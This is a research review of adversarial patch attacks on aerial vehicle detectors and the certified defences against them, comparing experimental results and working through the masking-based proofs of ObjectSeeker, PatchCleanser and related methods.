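### Printed patches seen from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had the clearest success with printed patches, in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They put A0-sized patches on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony 40 m above a street and from a drone 60 m above a car park. They measured the effect by dividing the average objectness score with the patch by the average without it. On the street, roof patches left between 20% and 34% of the original score. In the car park, they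 left 21%, 51% and 75% for the three cars. Strips laid around two of the cars on the street left 43% and 75%.

A car whose score starts at 0.9 would end at about 0.18 with the most effective of these patches and 0.67 with the least effective. Du and colleagues used a detection threshold of 0.5 when they prepared their images. At that threshold, the most effective patches would usually hide the car and the least effective would not.

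Woo and Lee's paper reports the same tests of printed patches from 40 and 60 m as Du and colleagues' paper. All eleven physical results match, as do the totals of 5,225 and 2,126 video frames, and the caption of Woo and Lee's results table cites the earlier paper. Later authors have missed this. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du and colleagues' 2021 paper as evidence that printed patches work from above, and Woo and Lee's 2026 paper as independent evidence that much of the effect is lost in printing.

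Du and colleagues also did not film a car under a random or plain printed sheet as a control, but their digital controls allow a rough comparison. On the street, random patches pasted into the images left about 71% of the objectness, far more than the printed patterns did, so the pattern itself probably caused most of the drop there. In the car park, random patches left 49%, and two of the three cars kept more than that under the printed patch, so the results at 60 m are hard to distinguish from the effect of covering the roof.

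The attackers also had the advantage of knowing the detector's weights and optimising each patch on photographs of the place where they later tested it.

Hartnett and colleagues fixed patches 4 feet (1.2 m) square to the roof of a Jeep in the Californian desert and also laid patches on the ground along its route. They filmed the Jeep from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 m). They ran four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN on the video and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. They concluded that such attacks are not a serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time.

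That test has two weaknesses: the digital patch was 48 m while the print was 1.2 m, and the patches were not designed to hide the car beneath them. They were optimised to raise the detector's overall error, which they did largely by producing false detections. In one digital test, mAP fell from 0.71 to 0.14 but the matching recall score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, so the detector still found nearly as many vehicles. Hartnett and colleagues note that an attacker who wanted to hide the Jeep would have little reason to attach such a patch to it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about purpose-built hiding patches, but it does show how poorly digital results can carry over to aerial photographs. The same prints produced many false detections in close-up phone photographs.

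The physical test by Shrestha and colleagues used toy-sized die-cast vehicles, photographed from distances scaled to match real flying heights. Of 24 pairs of photographs with and without the decal, 21 fell within the simulation's height range. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs. With no successes in 21 trials, the attack's true success rate is below 0.133 with 95% confidence. The simulated rate for views from almost overhead was 0.121, which is within that bound, so the test cannot show whether printing weakened the attack.

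The upper bound of 0.133 may be too low, because the calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent even though they came from only seven camera positions. Seven independent trials with no successes would give a bound of about 0.35. The session's only success came from a closer photograph, outside the simulated range, in which the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a rate of 0.121 from zero would require on the order of 100 usable pairs.

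### Looking for the patch instead of the car

A patch that hides a vehicle may itself be easy to detect. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) made 24 patches to disguise cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images, where the median object was 34 pixels across. He scored detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The patches cut the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector, trained to find patches, scored 0.68, so on average the patches were easier to detect than unpatched vehicles.

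Van Etten trained the patch detector on 10 of the 24 patches. It performed far below its average on two black-and-white patches outside that training set, missing them almost entirely, with F1 scores of 0.12 and 0.13. One of these two hid vehicles more effectively than any other patch. A patch detector can therefore catch patterns like those in its training set and still miss the most effective patch.

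The experiment had no unoptimised control, so we can't tell how much the patterns themselves contributed. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better, but this could be because they covered more of the vehicle or because an optimised pattern has more effect when it is larger and easier to see.

### Why the results disagree

The papers by Du and colleagues and by Woo and Lee present printed patches as a practical threat. Hartnett and colleagues consider the danger overstated, and Shrestha and colleagues argue that most of the reported success against detectors comes from the presence of an object. Their experiments differ in many ways, so the conclusions are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

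Target size probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Shrestha and colleagues tested only vehicles with at least 900 visible pixels. Even at 0.1 m per pixel, the example car has only 810, too few for their test. A decal on a large target leaves plenty of the vehicle for the detector to recognise, which may be why their control hid so few vehicles. The cars in Woo and Lee's training images were smaller (at the images' ground sample distance of 0.15 m, the example car measures 30 by 12 pixels), and the random roof pattern did far more damage.

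The detectors differed too. The largest digital effects are for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and patches achieved much less against a newer network in the 2022 benchmark. Woo and Lee's detector also started from an mAP of only 56.2%. If a model recognises many cars with little confidence, a smaller drop in confidence is enough to make it miss them, regardless of what is on the roof.

Height is a less certain explanation. In the simulation, the steep decline with height was for SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model. The four detectors showed no clear trend with viewing angle, and RetinaNet's results stayed close to the control throughout. Du and colleagues' weaker results at 60 m are consistent with an effect of height, but with three cars, two sites and different lighting, they cannot isolate that effect.

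Random noise, a printed cargo design and a plain grey square are all unoptimised controls, but they can affect a detector in different ways. A grey square made the simulated box truck easier to find. A small difference between patch and control might therefore mean that the patch's pattern is weak or that the control also impairs detection. Testing several controls would help to distinguish these explanations.

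The evidence suggests that patches pose a real but limited threat to the detection of cars filmed from a few tens of metres, when the attacker knows both the detector and the site. None of the printed tests used satellite images or reported a hidden car at 0.3 m per pixel. So little of the poster's pattern survives at that resolution that covering the car probably accounts for a larger share of the lost detections, but none of these studies tested this directly.

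### What each reading means for a certificate

If the optimised pattern causes most of the damage, many targets would still be detected under a plain cover but not under an attack. In the 2022 benchmark, for example, YOLOv2's AP on aircraft was 94.2% under noise and 6.3% under the optimised patch. A certificate could be most useful in this case, because the occlusion ceiling might be high, leaving many targets that a proof could protect from optimised patterns.

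If patches work mainly by covering the target, a certificate would have much less to offer. The threat would be no smaller, though. A plain cover is easier to make than an optimised patch because it requires no computing and no knowledge of the detector. Hartnett and colleagues reasonably ask that adversarial patches be compared with simple camouflage before anyone treats them as a serious danger. The comparison matters less to a defender, because a certificate for a given patch area applies to both.

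The results for the four simulated detectors suggest a third possibility, that neither the patch's pattern nor the occlusion it causes has much effect. In that case, a certificate would mainly protect against stronger attackers, such as one who can tailor the patch to a single image. Whether that protection justifies a loss of accuracy on unattacked images depends on who might attack. Someone who can alter the image file after capture could make such a patch, but it would be much harder for someone who has to print the patch and place it at the scene.

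Under any of these readings, the placement results matter for deciding what the certificate should cover. A proof against one roof poster would not cover the three strips around the car, which did about as much damage as the roof poster in the digital tests. It would also not cover posters on several cars at once, and the digital attacks on cars pasted patches onto many vehicles in the same image.

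## Certifying a detector by masking half the image at a time

An adversarial patch, such as a roof poster, can affect a detector only through the pixels it covers. If software blanks out all of those pixels first, the patch's design cannot change the detector's output. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2023, bases its certificate on this fact. It runs an ordinary detector on many partly blanked copies of the image, chosen so that some contain none of the patch. However, the copies that hide the whole patch may also hide all of a 15-pixel car.

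### From lines to boxes

ObjectSeeker works with any detector and needs no special training. Xiang and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. Draw k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image. If the image is W pixels wide, the vertical lines are ⌈W/(k + 1)⌉ pixels apart.
2. For each line, blank everything on one side and run the detector on the rest, then swap sides. The 2k lines give 4k masked images. The boxes that the detector finds in them are the masked boxes.
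3. Run the detector once on the unmasked image to get the base boxes.
4. Discard a masked box if a base box of the same class covers more than a fraction τ of its area.
5. Group the remaining masked boxes that largely coincide, and replace each group with one box that covers them all.
6. Return the base boxes and the merged boxes together.

The defaults are k = 30 and τ = 0.6, so each image takes 121 detector runs. The paper calls the blanked regions "halves", although most are larger or smaller than half the image.

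When there is no patch, the detector finds a car in the unmasked image and again, whole or in part, in many of the masked ones. Filtering removes most of these duplicates, which would otherwise count as false positives. With YOLOR, a one-stage detector, the full procedure lowered average precision (AP) on the VOC photographs only from 94.3% to 92.9%. If a patch hides the car in the unmasked image, no base box filters out the masked boxes, so they remain and the car is still detected.

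A blanked half covers any patch that lies entirely on its side of the line, whatever the patch's shape or size, so ObjectSeeker does not need the patch's dimensions.

### The certification test

Let b_gt be the labelled box of a car, and let r be one patch region that the threat model allows. The procedure takes every mask m that blanks the whole of r and looks at the boxes the detector finds in the masked image. It needs one masked box b_m that satisfies

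(|b_m|·τ − |b_m outside b_gt|) / |b_gt| > T

where the vertical bars mean area in pixels and T is the share of the car that the final detection must exceed. The car is certified if the procedure finds such a box for every r in the threat model. The 4k masked images are the same for every patch position, so the detector only has to process them once.

The proof begins with the patch formula, x′ = x·r + x″·(1 − r). The mask m is 0 wherever r is 0, so multiplying the attacked image by m removes the attacker's pixels:

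x′·m = x·m

The detector therefore receives the same masked image with or without the attack, and b_m is always among the masked boxes. The attacker can still change the base boxes and any masked image that still contains part of the patch, so the proof must also show that these changes cannot remove the car's detection during filtering and merging.

Suppose a base box b_b, perhaps one the attacker planted, causes the filter to discard b_m. Then b_b covers more than τ|b_m| pixels of b_m. At most |b_m outside b_gt| of those pixels can lie off the car, so b_b covers more than

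τ|b_m| − |b_m outside b_gt|

pixels of the car itself. Dividing by |b_gt| gives the left-hand side of the test. Any base box that removes b_m is therefore itself a good enough detection of the car, even if it really belongs to a neighbouring car. If no base box removes b_m, then b_m covers at least as much of the car as this bound requires. Merging only enlarges boxes, so it cannot reduce the share of the car that they cover.

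When T = 0, as in most of the published results, a masked box passes if more than 1 − τ of its area lies inside the labelled box. By default, 1 − τ is 40%.

### When the lines miss the car

Adhikari and colleagues cut their overhead images into squares of 1024 by 1024 pixels before detection. With k = 30, the lines on each square are 34 pixels apart, and a car of 15 by 6 pixels fits easily between them. If the car is parallel to the image edges and randomly positioned, a vertical line crosses it in 14 of 34 positions and a horizontal line in 5 of 34. About half of all such cars therefore have no line through them.

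If no line crosses the car, every mask covers all of it or none of it. Any mask that removes a patch on its roof also removes the car, so no certificate is possible unless the detector can infer the car from its shadow or other surroundings.

One line through the car is not enough either, because an over-patch can sit across the line, and then neither of that line's masks covers the whole patch. At most one vertical and one horizontal line can cross the small car, and a patch of 5 by 4 pixels can straddle both. Certified recall at the default setting is therefore zero for cars of this size, however good the detector is, unless it infers cars from their surroundings.

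At 0.1 m per pixel, the car is 45 pixels long and always has at least one vertical line through it. It has two in only 10 of 34 positions. In the other 24, a patch of 13 by 10 pixels can again straddle every line that crosses the car, so at most 29% of these cars could be certified.

A certificate is easier to obtain if the threat model fixes the poster at the centre of the roof. A vertical line then crosses an uncovered end of the car in 10 of 34 positions at the coarser resolution and 22 of 34 at the finer one. The certificate would not cover a poster on the bonnet.

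### How many lines a small car needs

A centred patch 5 pixels wide leaves 5 pixels uncovered at each end of the 15-pixel car. Lines no more than 5 pixels apart are certain to cross both ends. If e is the length of the shorter uncovered end in pixels, the requirement is

k ≥ W/e − 1

and the number of detector runs is 4k + 1. The table applies this to a 1024-pixel image. The patch widths allow for the worst alignment with the pixel grid, and the bicubic rows also allow for the filter spreading the patch's effect to nearby pixels.

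| Image | Car length | Patch width | Shorter uncovered end | Lines each way (k) | Detector runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m per pixel | 15 | 5 | 5 | 204 | 817 |
| 0.3 m, after bicubic resampling | 15 | 8 | 3 | 341 | 1,365 |
| 0.1 m per pixel | 45 | 13 | 16 | 63 | 253 |
| 0.1 m, after bicubic resampling | 45 | 16 | 14 | 73 | 293 |

The bicubic rows apply only if the software resamples the image before masking it. Masking the original pixels first removes the patch before the filter can spread it. The same holds for lossy compression if the defender receives the image before it is compressed.

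Even with this many lines, very little of the car stays visible to the detector. A line rarely falls exactly at the edge of the patch, so the mask usually also hides part of the car that the patch leaves uncovered. With lines 5 pixels apart and a centred patch, the best view of the small car shows between 3 and 5 of its 15 columns, or 18 to 30 pixels. With lines 16 pixels apart, the best view of the larger car shows between 7 and 16 of its 45 columns, or 126 to 288 pixels.

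Fewer lines would still leave some of the car visible. If the lines are 7 pixels apart, two always cross the small car, and the patch can straddle only one of them. This spacing requires 585 runs instead of 817, but in some positions the best view of the car is a single column of six pixels, which no detector is likely to recognise as a car.

In the published tests on VOC, adding lines beyond k = 30 hardly raised certified recall, but only 9.7% of VOC objects cover less than 1% of the photograph. At k = 30, the lines are about 3% of the image width apart, so several cross a typical VOC object. The small car is only 1.5% of the image width long and can fit between two lines. More lines also produce more masked boxes that can escape filtering, and AP fell by up to half a point as k rose over the range that Xiang and colleagues tested, which did not include values near 204.

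A defender who knows the poster's size can use masks better fitted to it. Xiang and colleagues point out that their framework accepts any set of masks as long as some of them remove the whole patch. For example, full-height vertical strips 9 pixels wide, starting every 5 pixels, would cover every position of a patch 5 pixels wide. That takes 204 masks and leaves at least 6 of the small car's 15 columns visible, usually with some at each end. Cars facing up or down the image would need a matching set of horizontal strips, bringing the total to about 410 detector runs. Rectangles of 9 by 8 pixels would leave more of the car visible but take about 42,000 runs. The proof still holds with either choice, but the defense can no longer handle patches of unknown size. The paper reports no results for such masks.

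### A box one pixel too large

Seeing part of the car is not enough, because the detector also has to draw a fairly tight box around it. Suppose the mask leaves the last 5 columns of the 15 by 6 car visible, and the detector draws a box that contains those 30 pixels and some road. At τ = 0.6 and T = 0, the calculation for a box of 8 by 8 pixels is

0.6 × 64 − (64 − 30) = 4.4

which is positive, so the car passes for that patch position. For a box of 9 by 9 pixels, it is

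0.6 × 81 − (81 − 30) = −2.4

and the car fails. The larger box still shows the user where the car is. It fails because 63% of its area is road. The test compares only areas, so it has to allow for a base box that covers 60% of the masked box without touching the car and causes the filter to discard it.

Those two boxes extend only onto the road. A box that extends over the blanked part of the car does better, because the test measures overlap with the whole labelled box, including the pixels the mask hides. If the detector draws an equal margin on all four sides of the visible 5 columns, a margin of 2 pixels passes and 3 fails. The larger car allows more error. With a 16-column end visible, a margin of 7 pixels passes and 8 fails.

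For the same reason, a detector that outlines a whole car after seeing one end gets credit for the whole outline. Training on partly covered cars might encourage detectors to do this, which would also help at higher values of T, since a box limited to the small car's 30 visible pixels scores at most 0.2.

Raising τ makes the test easier to pass. At τ = 0.8 the 9 by 9 box passes comfortably, because only a fifth of a masked box has to lie inside the car. But with a higher τ, filtering removes fewer duplicates, which lowers precision on ordinary images.

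The confidence threshold is another obstacle. ObjectSeeker ignores masked boxes below a separate confidence threshold, which was at least 0.8 for YOLOR on VOC. This threshold rises with the one for base boxes, and was 0.9 when the base threshold was 0.5. A detector is unlikely to assign a car such a high confidence score from 30 pixels of its bonnet. Lowering the threshold would certify more cars but also let in more false boxes, so anyone adapting the method to overhead images would have to choose the threshold again on overhead data.

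### Results on ground-level photographs

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on everyday photographs from VOC and COCO and on street scenes taken from a car, from KITTI. They used two detectors, YOLOR and a Mask R-CNN built on Swin Transformer. The table gives certified recall against one square patch covering 1% of the image, with T = 0 and the correct class label required.

| Dataset | Detector | Clean recall | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
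|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | 80% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | Swin | 80% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO | YOLOR | 60% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | Swin | 60% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| KITTI | YOLOR | 80% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | Swin | 80% | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

The over-patch column is the relevant one for a poster on a roof, and the method certifies fewer than a quarter of objects in every row of that column. Far-patch figures can be very misleading on their own. On KITTI, YOLOR has the highest far-patch figure in the table (82.3%) but the lowest over-patch figure (10.3%). Its far-patch figure exceeds its clean recall because the certificate accepts any overlap with the object, while clean recall requires an IoU above 0.5.

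These figures do not carry over to overhead images, and of the main differences, one makes certification easier and the other makes it harder. The 1% patch has a larger area than 47.2% of the objects in COCO and can hide many of them completely. The roof poster touches at most 22% of the example car, so it is a weaker attack in that respect. But most objects in VOC are large enough for several lines to cross them, while small cars seen from above are too small for this at the default spacing.

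Certified recall rose with object size in the VOC tests, most steeply for over-patches. Xiang and Mittal saw the same trend with DetectorGuard, the earlier certified defence. Detectors find large objects more easily when part of the image is missing, and a patch of fixed size leaves more of a large object uncovered.

Reducing image resolution far enough has a similar effect. With k = 10, reducing VOC images from 1280 to 640 pixels lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, matching the far-patch results, but at 320 pixels it fell to 41.2%. The reduction to 640 pixels also cut the running time on eight graphics processors from 117 to 40 milliseconds per image. This makes it worthwhile for everyday photographs, but halving the resolution of an overhead image at 0.3 m per pixel would leave the car about 7 by 3 pixels.

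All these results use the weakest form of the guarantee, T = 0. Raising T requires the final box to cover more of the object, which sharply reduces certified recall against over-patches. Averaged over all values of T from 0 to 1, YOLOR's certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for far-patches, 25.7% for close-patches and 4.35% for over-patches. Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 may be enough for counting objects, but that a robot steering around obstacles might need a higher value.

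Even a high T does not guarantee a tight box, since a box covering the entire image covers all of every object. The paper therefore includes a variant that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only against far-patches. With YOLOR, this variant certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects. The method has no comparable guarantee of a tight box against a patch on the car's roof.

### Large patches and several patches

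Later papers on patch defences often dismiss ObjectSeeker as unable to handle large or multiple patches. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PAD* that at least one masked image must contain no adversarial pixels, which is harder to achieve when patches are larger or more numerous. Wang and colleagues repeat this objection in their work on aerial car detection, citing *PAD*.

The PAD experiments appear to support this strongly. PAD looks for regions that do not fit their surroundings and blacks them out. Against one printable patch on photographs of pedestrians, the detector Faster R-CNN had a mean average precision (mAP) of 84.6% with PAD. With ObjectSeeker it had 49.7%, slightly below the 50.4% it had with no defense. Against one natural-looking patch, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 29.3% with ObjectSeeker and 64.9% without it.

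Those tests went beyond what ObjectSeeker's proof covers, as Jing and colleagues acknowledge. The printable and natural-looking attacks put a patch on almost every visible pedestrian, while the certificate assumes one patch in the image. Another attack used a single patch in the corner of the image but was not limited to hiding objects. The mAP score also penalises false boxes, which a certificate against hiding attacks does not cover, and ObjectSeeker keeps any false box that appears in the unmasked image. The low scores therefore do not contradict the proof, but they do show how ObjectSeeker performs when the proof's assumptions do not hold.

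The effect of a larger patch depends on where it is. When Xiang and colleagues increased the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed for close-patches and far-patches, because a masked half can cover a large patch as easily as a small one. Recall fell gradually for over-patches, which cover more of the object as they grow. For a small car seen from above, the poster covers only about 0.001% of the image but is large relative to the car, so the objection is sound, although the word "large" is misleading.

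With several patches, the outcome depends on their arrangement. One mask can cover any number of patches if they all lie on the same side of a line that leaves part of the car in view. A single row of parked cars with a poster on every roof might still pass, if a line along the row separates all the posters from one end of each car. In a car park with several rows, a car surrounded by cars with posters would fail, because any mask that leaves part of it visible also leaves a neighbour's poster visible. A patterned mat around the target defeats single masks in the same way.

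Using two masks at once handles some of these cases. Xiang and colleagues tested this against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, using every pair of 40 single masks on 200 VOC images with YOLOR. Certified recall was 51.7% when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close and 5.1% when they were over it. For one patch of the same total area, certified recall with the patch over the object was 18.0% on the full test set, but that test also used three times as many lines.

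Even 5.1% is an upper bound. There were too many pairs of patch positions to check them all, so the experiment checked one in 2,500, and checking the rest could only lower the figure. The trial shows that the method can be extended to two patches, but it did not fully certify any of the 200 images.

The amount of computation would be prohibitive for small cars. With k = 204, combining the masks in pairs gives about 209,000 masked images for a single 1024-pixel frame. Zheng and colleagues say the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches, and they consider this a significant barrier to adoption.

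In the same benchmark, adding a second patch barely changed ObjectSeeker's empirical result. On photographs of pedestrians under one particular attack, its AP with YOLOv3 was 69.2% for one patch and 68.9% for two. However, surviving one known attack is much easier than surviving every possible one. PAD and another empirical defence, NutNet, stayed above 80% with up to three patches.

Those higher scores may not hold for small objects in aerial images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD on driving images where many targets were small. On high-resolution images, PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it. On one of the five datasets, PAD raised the attack's success rate from 38% to 51%. ObjectSeeker's weakness on small targets therefore doesn't by itself imply that an empirical defense would do better.

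### No certified results on overhead datasets

Searches in December 2026 found no certified recall results for any method, including ObjectSeeker, on four widely used overhead datasets: DOTA, VisDrone, xView and COWC. DOTA contains aerial and satellite images with 16 kinds of labelled object, VisDrone contains drone images, and COWC contains overhead images of cars. The searches may have missed a result, but recent papers in the area are consistent with there being none.

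The closest match for VisDrone was *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024), which aims to protect detectors on drones from patches that conceal vehicles. Its defence is empirical, with no proof. The August 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues on aerial cars describes certified defences as rare in object detection, and its own defence is also empirical. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), which covers models that label whole overhead images, lists certified defences among the advances the field still needs.

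Most newer masking certificates are for classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the number of masked images needed for a proof but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. The October 2026 method by Zhou and colleagues certifies labels for whole images. Neither gives a certified recall for vehicles in an overhead scene.

Computing one would not require a new method, because Xiang and colleagues have released their code and the certification procedure needs only a trained detector, labelled images and a stated patch. A useful experiment would vary k and report certified recall separately for each size of vehicle, using a patch sized in metres. At the default k = 30 on 1024-pixel images, certified recall for the 15-pixel car would be zero because of the line spacing alone, so the result would not show whether the detector could recognise the part of the car that a poster leaves uncovered.

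## Certificates that come from classifiers and segmentation models

Most patch certificates are for image classifiers rather than detectors. They can still apply to vehicle detection if software cuts the scene into small crops and a classifier labels each one "vehicle" or "empty". The certificate then guarantees that no permitted patch can change a crop's label from "vehicle" to "empty".

The test case is the example car at 0.1 m per pixel, which measures 45 by 18 pixels, in a crop 64 pixels square. If the car is centred and horizontal in the image, 9 or 10 pixels remain at each end. The patch is a square 12 pixels wide, which covers the 12 by 8 pixel poster whether the car is horizontal or vertical. Allowing for misalignment with the pixel grid would increase the patch width to 13 pixels.

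### Voting over narrow strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, blank out almost all of the image, a step called ablation, and classify what remains. In their column version, each view keeps one full-height strip, s pixels wide. The strip moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edge, so a crop w pixels wide gives w views. The classifier's label for each view counts as one vote, and the label with the most votes is the final prediction.

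A patch m pixels wide affects only the views whose strip touches it, and there are m + s − 1 of those. With 4-pixel strips and a 12-pixel patch, that is 15 of the 64 views. In each one, the attacker can take a vote from "vehicle" and give it to "empty", which cuts the lead by two. If ties go to "empty", the certificate therefore requires

votes for "vehicle" − votes for "empty" > 2(m + s − 1)

on the clean crop. Here the lead must exceed 30, so if every view votes, "vehicle" needs at least 48 of the 64 votes.

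A car L pixels across appears in L + s − 1 views. An upright car is 18 pixels across and appears in only 21, so it fails. A sideways car appears in exactly 48, so every one of them has to vote correctly, including two that contain a single column of car and three of road. Substituting L + s − 1 into the condition gives a general limit:

L > w/2 + m

The strip width cancels out, so wider strips don't change this limit. For this crop and patch, L must be at least 45, and the sideways car barely meets that. With a 13-pixel patch, the sideways car fails too.

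There are several ways to improve the odds:

- **Strips in both directions.** Horizontal strips treat an upright car as vertical strips treat a sideways one. The system can run both votes and report a vehicle if either finds one.
- **Abstentions.** Levine and Feizi let a view abstain when it contains nothing useful. If all the views of bare road abstain, 31 votes are enough. The sideways car then has 17 to spare, but the upright one still fails.
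- **Tighter crops.** In a crop 45 pixels wide, every view contains some of the sideways car and 38 votes are enough. But something has to choose the crop. If a detector does it, a patch that hides the car from the detector leaves nothing to classify.
- **A lower threshold.** A defender who worries only about hiding attacks could report a vehicle whenever six views find one. The upright car's 21 views would then just suffice, since at least six are out of the patch's reach. But six mistaken views would also put a car on an empty road, and a patch lying on the road could affect 15.

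On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images against patches 5 pixels wide. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% against patches 42 pixels wide. Later versions do better. In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues list three that certify 38% to 41% of ImageNet images against patches 32 pixels wide, though all three classify only about 70% of clean images correctly.

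### Masking twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides a small part of the image instead of nearly all of it. Its masks are arranged so that at least one completely covers any permitted patch. The classifier labels the image under each mask in turn, and if all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds each of the other masks in turn. If a minority label stays the same under all of these second masks, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

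The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean crop correctly under every pair of masks. This is enough because one first-round mask covers the patch, and the label under that mask is "vehicle" whatever second mask is added. If all the first-round labels agree, they must therefore be "vehicle". If "vehicle" is in the minority, the second round keeps it. The second round rejects a wrong minority label, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label to "vehicle".

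The size of the masks depends on how far apart they are. Suppose masks M pixels wide start every s pixels. A patch p pixels wide sticks out of the first mask only if it starts at pixel M − p + 1 or later, counting from zero. The next mask catches it if that mask starts no later than this, so

M = p + s − 1

is the smallest safe width. For k positions along an image n pixels wide, the step is s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉. PatchCleanser's default of six positions gives a step of 9 and masks 20 pixels wide on the 64-pixel crop.

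| Positions per axis | Mask width | Masks | Pairs to check | Columns of the centred car that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 36 | 630 | 38 of 45 |
| 18 | 14 | 324 | 52,326 | 28 of 45 |
| 53 | 12 | 2,809 | 3,943,836 | 24 of 45 |

The worst pair of default masks leaves 240 of the centred car's 810 pixels visible. Almost half of those are in a strip three rows high that the masks miss. If the car sits five pixels higher in the crop, the strip disappears and only seven columns, or 126 pixels, remain visible.

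Smaller masks leave more of the car visible but take far longer to check. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks, or about 19 milliseconds per classifier run. At that rate, checking 3.9 million mask pairs would take about 20 hours per crop, although processing many copies at once would shorten this. Operation takes less time, because a clean crop needs no second round if all the first-round labels agree.

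At 0.3 m per pixel, the same stretch of ground is only 21 pixels wide, so moving the masks one pixel at a time is computationally practical. Masks of 5 by 4 pixels, which allow for misalignment, need 306 positions and 46,665 pairs. Two of them can hide 40 of the car's 90 pixels. That share is only slightly larger than at the finer resolution, but the classifier has to recognise a vehicle from the other 50 pixels.

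PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. It certified 89.1% of CIFAR-10 images against a 2.4% patch, compared with 56.2% for column voting. Certifying against several patches is harder because, for K patches, the classifier must be right under every combination of 2K masks. The three strips that Woo and Lee laid around a car would therefore require six masks at once. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% against one 2% patch and 45.8% against two 1% patches.

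The second round is needed to decide which of two conflicting labels is right. A defender concerned only with hiding attacks can skip it and report a vehicle whenever the classifier finds one in any singly masked copy, much as ObjectSeeker keeps boxes from any masked image. At least one mask removes the patch, so a classifier that finds the car in every singly masked copy of the clean crop will also find it in at least one copy of the attacked crop. With 12-pixel masks, this takes 2,809 classifier runs, and each mask leaves at least 666 of the car's 810 pixels visible. The drawback is again false positives, because a patch on an empty road needs to fool the classifier in only one copy.

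### Doing without pairs of masks

*CertMask* also tries to avoid the second round, but for attacks in either direction. It places masks so that at least k of them cover any possible patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. On the 64-pixel crop, covering every patch position once with 20-pixel masks takes 64 masks, and the sixfold coverage in its main experiments would take 384. A single mask hides at most 20 of the car's columns, a large improvement on 38.

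The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that the voting rule then returns the right label. The "exactly k" rule looks exploitable. With sixfold coverage, six copies are free of the patch and show the car. If the attacker's patch leaves a seventh copy correctly labelled and changes the label of the other 377 to "empty", no label appears exactly six times, and the majority label is wrong.

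CertMask's reported 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against 2% patches, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser, should therefore be treated with caution. It is close to the 74.3% that the PatchCleanser experiments found for Minority Reports, an earlier defence that uses a single round of masking and guarantees only that an attack will be detected.

Nakagawa and colleagues analyse the network directly, without masks. They divide the image into fixed groups of pixels and let the attacker change a limited number of groups by a limited amount. A patch that isn't aligned with the grid can overlap four groups. If the 64-pixel crop has 16 groups, each 16 pixels wide, the limits must allow an arbitrary 12-pixel patch across any four. Their best relaxation would then also allow every pixel in the crop to change by nearly a fifth of its full range. Few classifiers could be certified against changes that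 large, so the method suits small, bounded changes better than posters.

### Certified alarms

One round of masking is enough for a proof if the system is allowed to raise a warning. *PatchCensor* (2021), designed for vision transformers, certifies a clean image if every mask leaves its label unchanged, and it raises a warning whenever a masked label differs from the unmasked one. If a patch changes the label of a certified image, the mask that covers the patch restores the original label, and the disagreement triggers the warning.

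This guarantee concerns changes of label, so it does not help with a car that the classifier already misses. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that such an image may trigger a warning when it is clean, and that a patch can then suppress the warning without correcting the label. Their method, HiCert, guarantees a warning whenever the label of a patched version is wrong, whatever the label was before. It can also certify images with some mislabeled masked copies, provided that the classifier has low confidence in those labels, and it then treats low confidence as a reason to warn.

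On ImageNet with 2% patches, the gap between clean accuracy and certified accuracy was 9.1 points for the best earlier method and 0.1 points for HiCert. A gap that small could be misleading for small cars. A classifier given a car with 20 of its 45 columns hidden may well have low confidence, and HiCert can certify the crop by warning about it even when there is no patch. As Zhou and colleagues note, a system that warns about every image would certify all of them. Certified accuracy for a system that issues warnings should therefore be reported with its rate of warnings on clean crops.

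DetectorGuard, by Xiang and Mittal, adds an alarm to an ordinary object detector. A separate network converts the image into a grid of features, each depending on only a small area of the image. A classifier then slides a window over the grid and marks where it finds objects. If a cluster of marks has no matching box from the ordinary detector, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. If the classifier misses an object that the detector found, DetectorGuard keeps the detector's box, so performance on clean images drops by less than 1%.

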